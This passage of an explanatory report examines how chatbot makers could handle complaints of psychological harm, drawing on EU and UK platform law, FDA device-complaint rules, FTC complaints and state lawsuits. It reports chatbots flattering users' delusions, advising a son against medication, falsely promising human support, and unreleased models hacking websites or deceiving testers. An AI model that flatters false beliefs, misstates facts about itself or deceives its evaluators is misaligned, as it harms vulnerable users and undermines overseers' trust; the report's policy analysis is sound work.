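- **Transparency reports:** services must regularly publish how many notices they received, what they did about them and how long this took. Platforms also publish figures on appeals.

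Companies have a financial reason to take notices seriously. The DSA generally exempts them from liability for what users post, but they may lose this protection if they fail to act on a notice of illegal content, as Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok* explains.

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram discouraged people from using their reporting forms. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the Commission objected to unnecessary steps and to "dark patterns", deceptive designs that could confuse or dissuade users. People who appealed a decision could not explain their reasons or attach evidence, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. Meta denied breaking the law.

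That part of the case ended with a settlement of sorts. On November 30, 2026, the Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out, as set out in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists the details:

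- Users will reach the form for illegal content within two clicks, instead of 11 to 20.
- They can choose a common category, such as fraud, and no longer have to give a legal explanation.
- Meta will fill in details it already has, such as the user's name and the post's address.
- It will keep reports of illegal content separate from reports about its own rules, and remove "emotionally manipulative language", including prompts to consult a lawyer first.
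- People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files.

Other complaints against Meta continue. On December 3, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements and had not given them adequate tools to report the ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still respond before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

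The UK's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, imposes similar duties. Covered services must let people easily report illegal content and, where children are likely to use the service, content harmful to children. They must also have a complaints procedure that is easy to find, is simple enough for children to use, and leads to appropriate action. Users can complain about a removed post, a suspended account or the company's failure to meet its duties. On services where users share content, some people without an account can also complain, including the parents of a child who uses the service and adults who help another adult use it. Letting these people complain would be a good model for AI companies, since relatives file many reports of psychological harm.

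Transparency reports under these laws are useful for checking how a company handles complaints but poor for estimating how many people are harmed. Béjar (2023) told the US Senate that Meta's public figures "grossly understated" how often users experienced harm. Meta publishes "prevalence", its estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. If that share is 0.05 percent and rule-breaking posts are spread at random, a user who sees 1,000 posts in a week has a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one. Many users can therefore see rule-breaking content even when prevalence is low, and prevalence excludes posts that hurt people without breaking a rule.

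### Which duties reach chatbots

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on August 31, 2026. The label applies to search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI counted about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search features in the six months to September 2026. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce several risks from its service, including harm to users' physical and mental well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

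It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the search function clearly falls under the new duties, but that most people mainly use the chat, which doesn't necessarily search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messaging, which suggests that it could treat ChatGPT's chat separately. But the DSA also requires companies to assess systems related to the designated service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat on that basis. Small's months with Solara would matter to the assessment only if the chat were included.

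The DSA's rules on notices and appeals apply to hosting services and online platforms, but the DSA does not specify whether a search engine is either. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform, because it stores what users type and lets them publish custom versions of the chatbot. Their reading is plausible, but they acknowledge that scholars have not reached a consensus on how to classify search engines.

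| DSA duty | Written for | Position of ChatGPT | Value for a psychological harm report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of illegal content | Hosting services | OpenAI has a form, but the legal category is disputed | Low, unless the reply was illegal |
| Reasons for restrictions | Hosting services | Disputed | Low, because they explain action against users |
| Appeals | Online platforms | Disputed, with custom versions the clearest case | Low, because they review the same rules |
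| Transparency reports | Online services generally | OpenAI publishes them | Indirect |
| Risk assessment, audits and data for researchers | Very large platforms and search engines | Due by January 2027, at least for search | Potentially high |

Even if every duty applied, the reporting rules would help Small little, because it isn't illegal for a chatbot to tell someone she has lived 42,000 years. The risk assessment is more promising because it doesn't depend on finding illegal content. OpenAI would have to consider how its product affects mental well-being, and an independent auditor would check its work. Approved researchers could also request data on these risks, perhaps including the error rates missing from OpenAI's estimates of psychosis and mania.

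The UK law has a similar gap. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search several websites or let users share AI-generated content with each other. This would include many role-play characters that users publish for others, but not necessarily a private conversation in which the chatbot only generates text. Some newer laws written specifically for AI go further.

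### What AI companies could copy

The survey is probably the most useful thing for AI companies to copy, because it includes people who would never complain. A company could ask a random sample of users whether, in the past week, they had lost sleep over a conversation with the chatbot, quarrelled with someone about it, or spent money because of what it told them. Many people could answer these questions accurately while still believing the chatbot. The company shouldn't ask whether the chatbot made them delusional, since people who don't recognize their delusions would answer no.

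Severe harm is much rarer than the bad experiences Instagram users report in a given week, so the sample would need to be large. If 270,000 people each answered five of 22 questions, about 61,000 would answer any given one. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07 percent, only about 43 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania, leaving a margin of error of roughly 30 percent either way. The company could ask every respondent the most important questions, or include extra heavy users and correct for this in the results. It could also add the questions to the A/B tests it already runs on new models, to compare versions on reported harm as well as on how much people like them.

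AI companies should also give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons need to cover more than which rule was broken, which is what a platform explains about a post. Someone who has been through a delusional spiral needs to know which conversations staff read, whether they found a fault in the chatbot's behaviour, and whether the current model still has it. Small would learn nothing new from a reply such as "We found no violation of our policies".

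An appeal would have helped Allan Brooks, who wrote to OpenAI's support desk three times because he had no other way to challenge its answers. A different employee with access to the conversation log should decide the appeal, and should ask whether the model behaved badly instead of checking again for a violation. Meta's new text box and attachments would suit this kind of case, although the limit of three files may be too low for a conversation that lasted three weeks.

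Companies could also publish how many psychological harm reports they receive, how quickly a person answers, how many go to the safety team and how many lead to a change in the model. Readers would need to interpret the totals carefully, because reports can rise while harm falls. Suppose 100,000 users suffer harm and 1 percent report it, which produces 1,000 reports. If the company then reduces the number of harmed users by a third and introduces a better form that 3 percent of them use, it will receive 2,000 reports. Without a survey alongside these figures, the company would appear to be causing more harm.

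The platforms' remedies are much harder for AI companies to copy. A platform can warn or ban the author of a post, and deleting the post keeps anyone else from seeing it. Béjar's early redesign also relied on the author, since it worked by helping one person write to another. A chatbot's reply comes from a system the company itself made, so there is no separate author to warn, ban or write to. Deleting one conversation also doesn't stop the same model from writing something similar to another user.

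Platforms also face harm that no single post causes. In the unadjusted BEEF figures, 39.4 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds who had a bad experience felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. Most of those posts presumably broke no rule, and removing any one of them would have achieved little. To reduce this harm, Instagram would have to change which posts it recommends and how often, much as an AI company has to change its model to reduce sycophancy.

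An AI company also has a stronger conflict of interest than a social media platform when it judges a complaint. When Instagram removes a cruel comment, it can blame the person who wrote it, but if OpenAI accepts that ChatGPT reinforced a user's delusion, it admits a fault in its own product, and the user may use that admission in court. Outside review would therefore be especially valuable for these complaints, but the DSA's dispute bodies mainly review decisions about users' content and accounts.

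## How medical device makers handle complaints

In the United States, medical device makers must treat a complaint as possible evidence that their product hurt someone. Even if nobody broke a rule, they must record the complaint, look into the cause and decide within weeks whether to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. These requirements rarely apply to chatbots, but AI companies could learn from the rules' design and failures.

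### A complaint about an insulin pump

Suppose a woman phones the maker of her insulin pump on Monday, March 2. The pump gave her too much insulin overnight, she lost consciousness, and paramedics revived her. Federal rules in Part 820 cover how the maker records and investigates complaints, and those in Part 803 cover what it must tell the FDA.

On February 2, 2026, the FDA changed Part 820 to build it around ISO 13485, an international quality standard, according to the FDA's *Quality and Compliance (Medical Devices)*. The FDA also edited Part 803 to match, but described the edits as "non-substantive and editorial".

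1. **Receipt.** The phone call is enough. Makers must report adverse events that people describe to them verbally or in writing, as *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use* notes, so the woman doesn't have to find the right form.
2. **Complaint record.** The maker writes down the device's name and identifying codes, the date, the caller's contact details and what she said. It later adds any corrective action and any reply to her. eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists these fields.
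3. **Reporting decision.** Staff check whether the event meets one of the triggers in the table below. Hers does, because it was life-threatening.
4. **Investigation.** The maker must investigate a complaint if the device may have failed to meet its specifications. Engineers might read the pump's log and find that a new software version miscalculates doses. If the maker has already investigated a similar complaint, it can skip this step but must record why.
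5. **Report to the FDA.** The maker has until April 1 to send the report, even if its engineers are still working.
6. **Correction.** The maker repairs the software. It must also feed its complaint data into a formal process for removing the causes of faults and preventing new ones, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Medical device complaint handling guide*.
7. **Publication.** The FDA adds the report to a public database. Each entry gives the device, the maker, the type of event, the dates and a short narrative, as *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* describes.

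For decades, that database was MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single system for all the products it regulates, and planned to move device reports there by the end of May. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), a guide published that June, describes the new system as MAUDE's replacement.

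CustomsMobile's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* reproduces the rule for 30-day reports, and eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit* contains the rule for 5-day reports.

| Trigger | Deadline after the maker becomes aware |
|---|---|
| The device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury | 30 calendar days |
| The device malfunctioned, and a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury | 30 calendar days |
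| A reportable event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 work days |
| The FDA has asked in writing for 5-day reports on this kind of event | 5 work days |

A maker can learn that urgent action is needed from a trend or a single event. If staff notice on Friday, March 20, that several callers have described the same kind of overdose and that all the pumps need an urgent fix, the maker has until March 27 to report the problem. OpenAI had no such deadline when Sam Altman received a cluster of strange emails in March 2025.

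The complaint record would also have helped Allan Brooks. Part 820 doesn't specify what a maker must write back to a complainant, but his three emails and OpenAI's answers would have been in one file, with no corrective action recorded. An inspector who read the file could have seen that nobody had investigated. If a device maker breaks these rules, its product is legally "adulterated", and the FDA can act against both the product and the people responsible.

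### Reporting before proof

Most importantly, a maker may have to report harm before anyone has proved the cause. It must report when it has information that "reasonably suggests" that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this covers cases where the device "was or may have been a factor", whether through a malfunction, inadequate design, poor labelling or user error. The pump maker therefore can't wait for its engineers to find the fault before reporting the event, or decline to report it because the woman may have entered the wrong dose.

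The same standard would help a company that receives a report of psychological harm. Staff could forward the report without deciding whether the user was already ill or whether chatbots can cause psychosis. They would need to establish only that the chatbot may have been a factor, and a chat log full of encouragement from the chatbot would usually be evidence of that.

Early reporting also lets a regulator compare cases that no single company or hospital could interpret. Ten ambiguous events may show a pattern when they all involve the same software version. Makers have less to fear from reporting because, under the rules, a report isn't necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. An AI company that worries about its support emails appearing in court would probably value similar protection.

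The drawback is that the database includes many events that the devices did not cause. The FDA warns users that entries may be inaccurate and include unverified claims, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The firm expects the new system's better search tools to attract more campaigners and plaintiffs' lawyers, some of whom may take the numbers out of context.

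### Psychological injury and the definition of serious injury

The definition of serious injury was written for physical harm. According to eCFR, an injury or illness is serious if it is life-threatening, permanently impairs a body function or damages a body structure, or requires intervention to prevent that permanent harm. The table applies this definition to harms that chatbot users and their families have described. The judgments in the table are based on a plain reading of the definition and are not FDA rulings.

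| Harm in which a chatbot may have been a factor | Reportable as death or serious injury? |
|---|---|
| Death by suicide | Yes, as a death |
| Suicide attempt that needs emergency treatment | Yes, as life-threatening |
| Hospital stay for psychosis | Arguable; depends on whether treatment prevented permanent impairment |
| Three-week delusion followed by recovery | Probably not |
| Months of emotional dependence | Probably not |
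| Lost job, savings or marriage | No |

Permanence is especially hard to judge because nobody can tell within 30 days whether a first psychotic episode will leave lasting damage. A person may also recover from the delusion but never regain their marriage or reputation. Brooks and Micky Small probably would not have met the definition.

The malfunction trigger could cover some of these cases, because it applies even if no one has been seriously injured yet. A maker might reason that a chatbot that assured Brooks he wasn't delusional could contribute to a suicide if it did the same with someone else. But a device malfunctions only when it fails to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended. An insulin pump has a specified dose, while a chatbot may have no specified limit on how often it can agree with a false belief.

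Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has recently discussed how to test generative AI devices, including chatbots, but not how makers should write the design requirements that the tests would check. For its requirements, an AI company could start with the rules it already publishes. If OpenAI treated its Model Spec as a set of design requirements, a reply that broke them would count as a failure, and staff would have a reason to investigate even when the user had broken no rules.

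### Late reports, missing reports and missing totals

Device makers often miss their deadlines for reporting adverse events. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined makers' initial reports to MAUDE from September 2019 to December 2022. These covered 13,587 deaths, 1,552,268 injuries and 2,866,693 malfunctions, according to Physician's Weekly (2025).

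About 600,000 of these 4.4 million reports, or 13.6 percent, were late. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* states that more than two-thirds of the late reports arrived over six months after the maker learned of the event. Other reports had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were on time. Together, these two groups made up nearly 30 percent of the total (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

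TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns* reports that three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8 percent of the late reports. The FDA could therefore reduce the delays considerably by pressing a few companies. This would be harder with AI companies, which have no common deadline to measure them against.

The database also misses events that nobody reported. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events, but the FDA only encourages patients, caregivers and health professionals to do so. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of devices that treat heart rhythm disorders, warns that under-reporting is substantial.

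Many reports contain too little information to establish a cause. *Polydioxanone implants* found 1,278 malfunction and injury reports about implants made from a material that dissolves in the body. In most cases, investigators could not recover the implant or had no further information, so they couldn't tell whether the problem came from a faulty implant or a surgical mistake. AI companies have an advantage because they often still have the conversation, and they can replay it if they have also kept the model.

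Searching the narratives with software also introduces errors. The catheter study sorted reports by keyword, and its software could not recognise negation, so a narrative stating that the patient did not have a stroke could count as a stroke. A company that searched complaints for "suicidal" would make the same mistake with a user who wrote "I was never suicidal, but I lost my job".

The most serious gap for anyone comparing products is the missing count of how many people used each device. The polydioxanone review found over 4,000 reports about Vicryl, a brand of surgical suture, about three times as many as for the implants in the same period. But if surgeons used Vicryl ten times as often, its rate of reported problems would be less than a third of the implants' rate. For the EndoAnchor study, which examined a device that holds artery grafts in place, researchers had to ask the manufacturer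 how many systems doctors had used, and were told about 7,000.

Chatbot companies know how many people use their products, so they could publish that number alongside their complaint counts. Suppose a chatbot with 800 million weekly users generates 1,000 psychological harm reports a year, and a companion app with one million users generates 50. The chatbot has 20 times as many reports, but the app's rate per user is 40 times as high. These rates would cover only reported harm, so they could also differ because one company has a better reporting form or more loyal users.

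BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial, published with the study of late reports, that called MAUDE a "useful adjunct" to active surveillance. Active surveillance looks for harm in routine health records instead of waiting for reports. For an AI company, the nearest equivalents are surveys of random users and searches of conversations.

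### When a chatbot is a medical device

Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) quotes the legal definition, which covers products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, or to affect the body's structure or functions. The FDA infers intent from the company's statements and the product's design and distribution. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would normally qualify.

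The law excludes from its definition of a medical device any software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that gives people with a psychiatric diagnosis a coping "skill of the day". Most mental health apps are marketed as wellness products that the agency has not reviewed.

General assistants such as ChatGPT usually aren't medical devices, because their makers offer them for many purposes and don't present them as treatments. Small, for example, used ChatGPT for her writing projects. A user relying on ChatGPT as a therapist doesn't change what OpenAI intended it for, but a company that advertised its assistant to people with depression might make it a medical device.

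According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), two researchers, Agnew and Ong, told the agency's advisers that many general chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. These cases are less clear because the company designed the chatbot but may never have wanted it to make that claim.

### The FDA's position on mental health chatbots

The FDA held an advisory meeting on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not cover widely available AI tools. By then, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health.

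FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical prescription chatbot that adults with major depression would use alone at home. Members saw benefits, especially earlier and broader access to therapy in rural areas, but worried about invented information, missed warning signs and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. They wanted the maker, after release, to watch for declining performance and overuse and to give clinicians and patients a clear way to report adverse events.

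Members considered the chatbot much riskier if sold without a prescription, particularly if it also diagnosed users. When FDA staff asked about prescribing it to depressed children, the group fell silent. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say", Bhatt said, according to Law360.

Public speakers disagreed about how far regulation should go. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, an organisation for young people with chronic conditions, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that existing rules already dealt with the main risks. In response to the idea of separate categories, health policy researcher Diana Zuckerman pointed out that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Her point also applies to complaints, because a user's condition can change without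 changing the product's legal status.

The committee could only advise, and the next public step came on August 18, 2026, when FDA issued *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), a discussion paper that covers all kinds of these devices. FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated tests and regular review of samples by clinicians. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it, and that it may need more legal powers to require the new monitoring.

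Comments on the FDA's framework for generative AI medical devices closed on October 19. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported a risk-based framework but wanted software outside the legal definition of a device to stay outside it. The FDA received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop a policy in early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker by an app maker, counted 1,614 authorised AI devices that September, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

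### A chatbot complaint under the device rules

Suppose the FDA had authorised the committee's hypothetical chatbot, and a patient's sister emailed the maker. She says her brother has barely slept for a week, the chatbot agreed that only he could end a war, and he is now in hospital with psychosis. The maker would first have to check whether anyone was in immediate danger, as in any triage of harm reports. The table shows the rest of the procedure.

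| Step | What works as written | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The sister's email counts | The rules should make clear whether a complaint typed to the chatbot counts too |
| Complaint record | Contact details, date, description, reply | Add the model version, memory settings, length of use and consent to read the log |
| Reporting decision | The chatbot may have been a factor, so staff need no proof | Add psychosis and other severe psychological harm to the definition of serious injury |
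| Investigation | The maker must look for a failure | Specify how the chatbot should respond to delusions, then replay the conversation |
| Report to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 work days for an urgent danger | Send a summary and the key messages, not the whole log |
| Correction | The maker must address the cause | Retest the model on similar conversations, since a fix may only make the behaviour rarer |
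| Publication | A public entry with a short narrative | Add the number of users and remove details that could identify the patient |

Under the current rules, staff could spend almost all the time before the deadline arguing about whether the hospital stay was a serious injury. A list of qualifying events would be quicker to apply. It could include a first episode of psychosis, a suicide attempt and any psychiatric admission, whether or not the damage seemed permanent.

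Correction could also fail because the maker may not control the model. A small company might build its therapy chatbot on a general model from OpenAI or Google. Under the approach in the FDA's discussion paper, the agency would evaluate the finished product, not the underlying model alone, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Part 820 also doesn't bind component makers. The small company would therefore have to investigate the sister's complaint, but only its supplier could retrain the model. The two companies would need a contract requiring the supplier to accept such reports and act on them.

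If the brother had used ChatGPT instead, the device rules would not require OpenAI to take any of these steps, including investigating and reporting. His sister could still send the FDA a voluntary report.

### The case against copying the device system

Cost is an obvious objection. If OpenAI received 5,600 reports of psychological harm a week, as assumed earlier, it would need about 23 staff to spend 10 minutes on each. It would need 420 if a full record, investigation and regulatory report took three hours. The rule on similar complaints would reduce that number, because one investigation could cover many users whom the chatbot had praised for the same kind of discovery. But a company could also abuse the rule by calling every delusional spiral "similar" and not reading any more logs.

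Reports based on weak evidence could also overwhelm the regulator. A device maker must act on information "from any source", which might include an AI company's own classifiers. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal intent. If the company had to report one in ten of them because a reply might have contributed, it would send about 6.2 million reports a year. The FDA has been processing about six million reports a year for all the products it regulates. Many of the new reports would concern the same people in different weeks, and most would probably involve no serious injury. Officials might overlook the few that revealed a new fault.

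Reporting a chatbot conversation raises greater privacy problems than reporting a faulty pump. The federal report form includes the patient's name or another identifier, age, gender and weight. The FDA keeps identifying details out of its public database, but a description of a user's marriage and secret theory could identify that person without a name. The duty to report also doesn't depend on the user's consent. Brooks had come to believe that a national security agency was watching him. If OpenAI had sent his case to the government, finding out could have made that fear worse.

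Device status would bring many duties besides complaint handling, including quality controls and sometimes clinical trials before release. These duties make sense for a product that treats depression, but much less for one that mostly helps people write emails and code. Device status could even work against users. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen warned the FDA's committee that companies might use an official authorisation as a defence when people they had harmed sought redress.

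Most of these objections concern reports to the government and the legal status of a device, so an AI company could avoid them by using the same threshold internally. Support staff would have 30 days to send the safety team every report in which the chatbot may have contributed to serious harm, including psychological harm. They would have five working days if several reports pointed to the same urgent fault. Under that rule, Brooks's complaint would have reached the safety team by the end of June 2025, while GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's default model.

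## Reports to regulators, courts and public databases

People whose complaints an AI company does not resolve can take them to a regulator, a support group, a journalist or a court. None of these can change a model, and few can check what happened in a conversation, but some can force a company to hand over its records. Companies rarely have a legal duty to tell anyone that a user has suffered psychological harm.

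### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law and accepts complaints from the public about any business. Two news outlets used freedom of information requests to obtain complaints that mentioned ChatGPT. WIRED received 200, dating up to August 2025. Only a handful alleged serious psychological harm, all filed since March 2025, when users captivated by ChatGPT were also writing to Sam Altman.

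Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* covers 93 complaints made over about a year, which probably overlap with WIRED's. Some concerned everyday problems, such as a subscription that was hard to cancel. Gizmodo printed eight of the complaints, most of them about psychological harm. In March 2025, a Utah woman reported that ChatGPT was telling her delusional son not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. She had not complained to OpenAI because she could not find a contact number.

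A Virginia user in their early sixties complained to the FTC after being awake for more than 24 hours, afraid of assassins because of a story that ChatGPT had presented as real. The user wanted OpenAI to investigate the chat logs, have a person contact them, acknowledge the harm in writing and pay compensation. The FTC could not arrange any of this because it doesn't resolve individual complaints. It stores them in a database that law enforcement agencies search for patterns, so someone who needs an answer or urgent help also has to look elsewhere.

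The FTC also can't tell from a complaint alone whether it is true. It removed identifying details from the copies it released, so Gizmodo could not check the claims either. OpenAI could easily investigate some complaints. A user in Washington state gave the date and length of the conversation, 71 exchanges in 57 minutes, which should be enough to find the log. The same complaint contains the phrase "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that a chatbot wrote part of it. A user in North Carolina alleged that the company had stolen their "soulprint" and said they felt very alone. An official looking for fraud might dismiss that complaint, although the user may have needed help more than most.

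The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and some harm reports fit that description better than others. The Pennsylvania user could point to a plainly false statement about the service, because ChatGPT had told them that human support was on its way. Micky Small could too, because ChatGPT kept telling her that its story was real. But the FTC would still have to show that OpenAI, and not just its chatbot, had misled or unfairly harmed consumers.

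### Support groups, journalists and lawsuits

The other outside routes differ mainly in the evidence they can obtain.

| Route | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FTC complaint | That someone made an allegation, and when | Nobody routinely checks the story |
| Support group | What the chatbot wrote, if the user shares the log | Members choose to come forward |
| Journalist | Events outside the chat, from interviews and documents | Covers few cases, usually dramatic ones |
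| Lawsuit | What the company knew, from records it must disclose | Slow, and the claims may never reach a verdict |
| Public incident database | That a news outlet reported the event | Relies on the outlet's checking |

Support groups have given researchers some of their best evidence. The Human Line Project removed identifying details from users' chat logs and shared them with Moore and colleagues, with the users' consent. Journalists referred other participants whose stories they had already checked. The researchers left out some logs that were difficult to process, such as image files, so users who want others to examine their case can make this easier by exporting the conversation as text.

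The same person can appear in several of these sources. Allan Brooks spoke to journalists, sued OpenAI and helped Moore and colleagues find participants. Anyone adding up cases from support groups, news stories and court files could count him three times.

A lawsuit is the only route in the table that lets a user force the company to disclose what it did with a complaint. The user's original email is therefore valuable even if support answered it badly, because it proves the company received a warning on a particular date.

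### The attorneys general letter

On December 9, 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot replies. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Character Technologies and xAI. Attorneys General (2025) made 16 demands and told the companies to commit to them by January 16, 2026. They warned that companies without adequate safeguards may be breaking existing state laws, though the letter itself is not a law or a court order. They also said many of their offices had received complaints about chatbots' conversations with children, so parents can also report harm to a state attorney general.

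Among other demands, the attorneys general wanted companies to keep a public log of incidents and what they did about them, publish their response times, and release statistics on complaints about sycophancy. They also wanted companies to tell users "promptly, clearly, and directly" if they had been exposed to potentially harmful replies. Companies were to offer complaint channels, including anonymous ones, and test that they work. They were also to publish a protocol for when they would report conversations about self-harm, violence or illegal drug use to mental health professionals, police or parents.

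Much of this closely follows proposals that Georgetown Law published five weeks earlier. Their three authors had all held senior posts at US consumer protection agencies. Both lists even put users' complaint channels under a heading about employees and contractors who raise concerns, which suggests that the attorneys general worked from the Georgetown text.

| Subject | Georgetown, November 2025 | Attorneys general, December 2025 |
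|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Public log with corrective measures | Same |
| Response time | Published, for example 24 hours for high-risk replies | Same |
| Complaints | Sort those about sycophancy and publish statistics | Same |
| Notice to users | Direct, with specific examples | Prompt, clear and direct |
| Complaint channels | Test that they are easy to use | Test that they work |
| Public database of AI failures | Mandatory | Not mentioned |

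Georgetown's list of questions for companies is more useful for judging a complaint channel. It includes what percentage of people who complained received a confirmation or an outcome, how long this typically took, and how many complaints about sycophancy the company resolved within 24, 48 and 72 hours.

A company could meet the 24-hour target without helping anyone, because neither list defines a "response" and an automated message like the first one Brooks received might count. The figures would be more informative if companies published the time until a person replied and, separately, the time until someone examined the conversation.

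The attorneys general also defined their terms very broadly. In their letter, a "delusional output" is any reply that is false or likely to mislead, including one in which the chatbot presents itself as human-like. Even a wrong train time would qualify. If a company used this definition for its incident log, such errors would make the reports from people in crisis hard to find. The company would do better to log false replies only where they may have contributed to harm.

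Notifying users raises a similar problem of scale. OpenAI could have told everyone who used ChatGPT in late April 2025 that the withdrawn update had been too sycophantic, but most of them had probably lost nothing, and a general notice would have been easy to ignore. Georgetown's version, with specific examples, would be more helpful. A user who had spent weeks on an imaginary discovery might take more notice of three passages from their own conversation in which the chatbot praised the discovery without basis.

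The companies' first public answers were brief. OpenAI told reporters that it was reviewing the letter and shared the attorneys general's concerns. Its statement quoted by California Insider described its work on recognising distress but did not commit to an incident log, response times or complaint statistics. Perplexity said it led the industry in making AI more accurate, while Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) reports that the coalition had also asked for meetings. No company's formal reply to the 16 demands appears to be public.

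### Lawsuits and investigations in 2026

States soon moved from letters to lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's case against Character.AI as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) calls the suit the first by a state against the company. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, and the company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

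On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Five of the eight had signed the December letter, as had Kentucky and Florida. The states allege that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and works with outside experts. The alleged conduct may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers, though the states doubt that the current chatbot is any safer.

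These suits could help people who never complained, because a state can seek changes for all its residents. They do less for an individual who wants an explanation. A state's lawyers may use a user's story as an example, but they represent the state, and the user can't control whether it settles.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm, particularly to children. It started another investigation in the summer of 2026, and CBS News confirmed in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had received subpoenas over possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

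The FTC demanded documents from large AI companies on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long. On October 26, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, Curi (2026) reported that day in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

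The FTC's investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. None of the reported requests mentions users' complaints or psychological harm, so it would be a mistake to read the investigation as a response to the complaints that Gizmodo and WIRED obtained. The documents could still be relevant if a company has advertised its chatbot as safe for people in distress, because the FTC could compare that marketing with what the chatbot's safeguards did.

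### What companies must report by law

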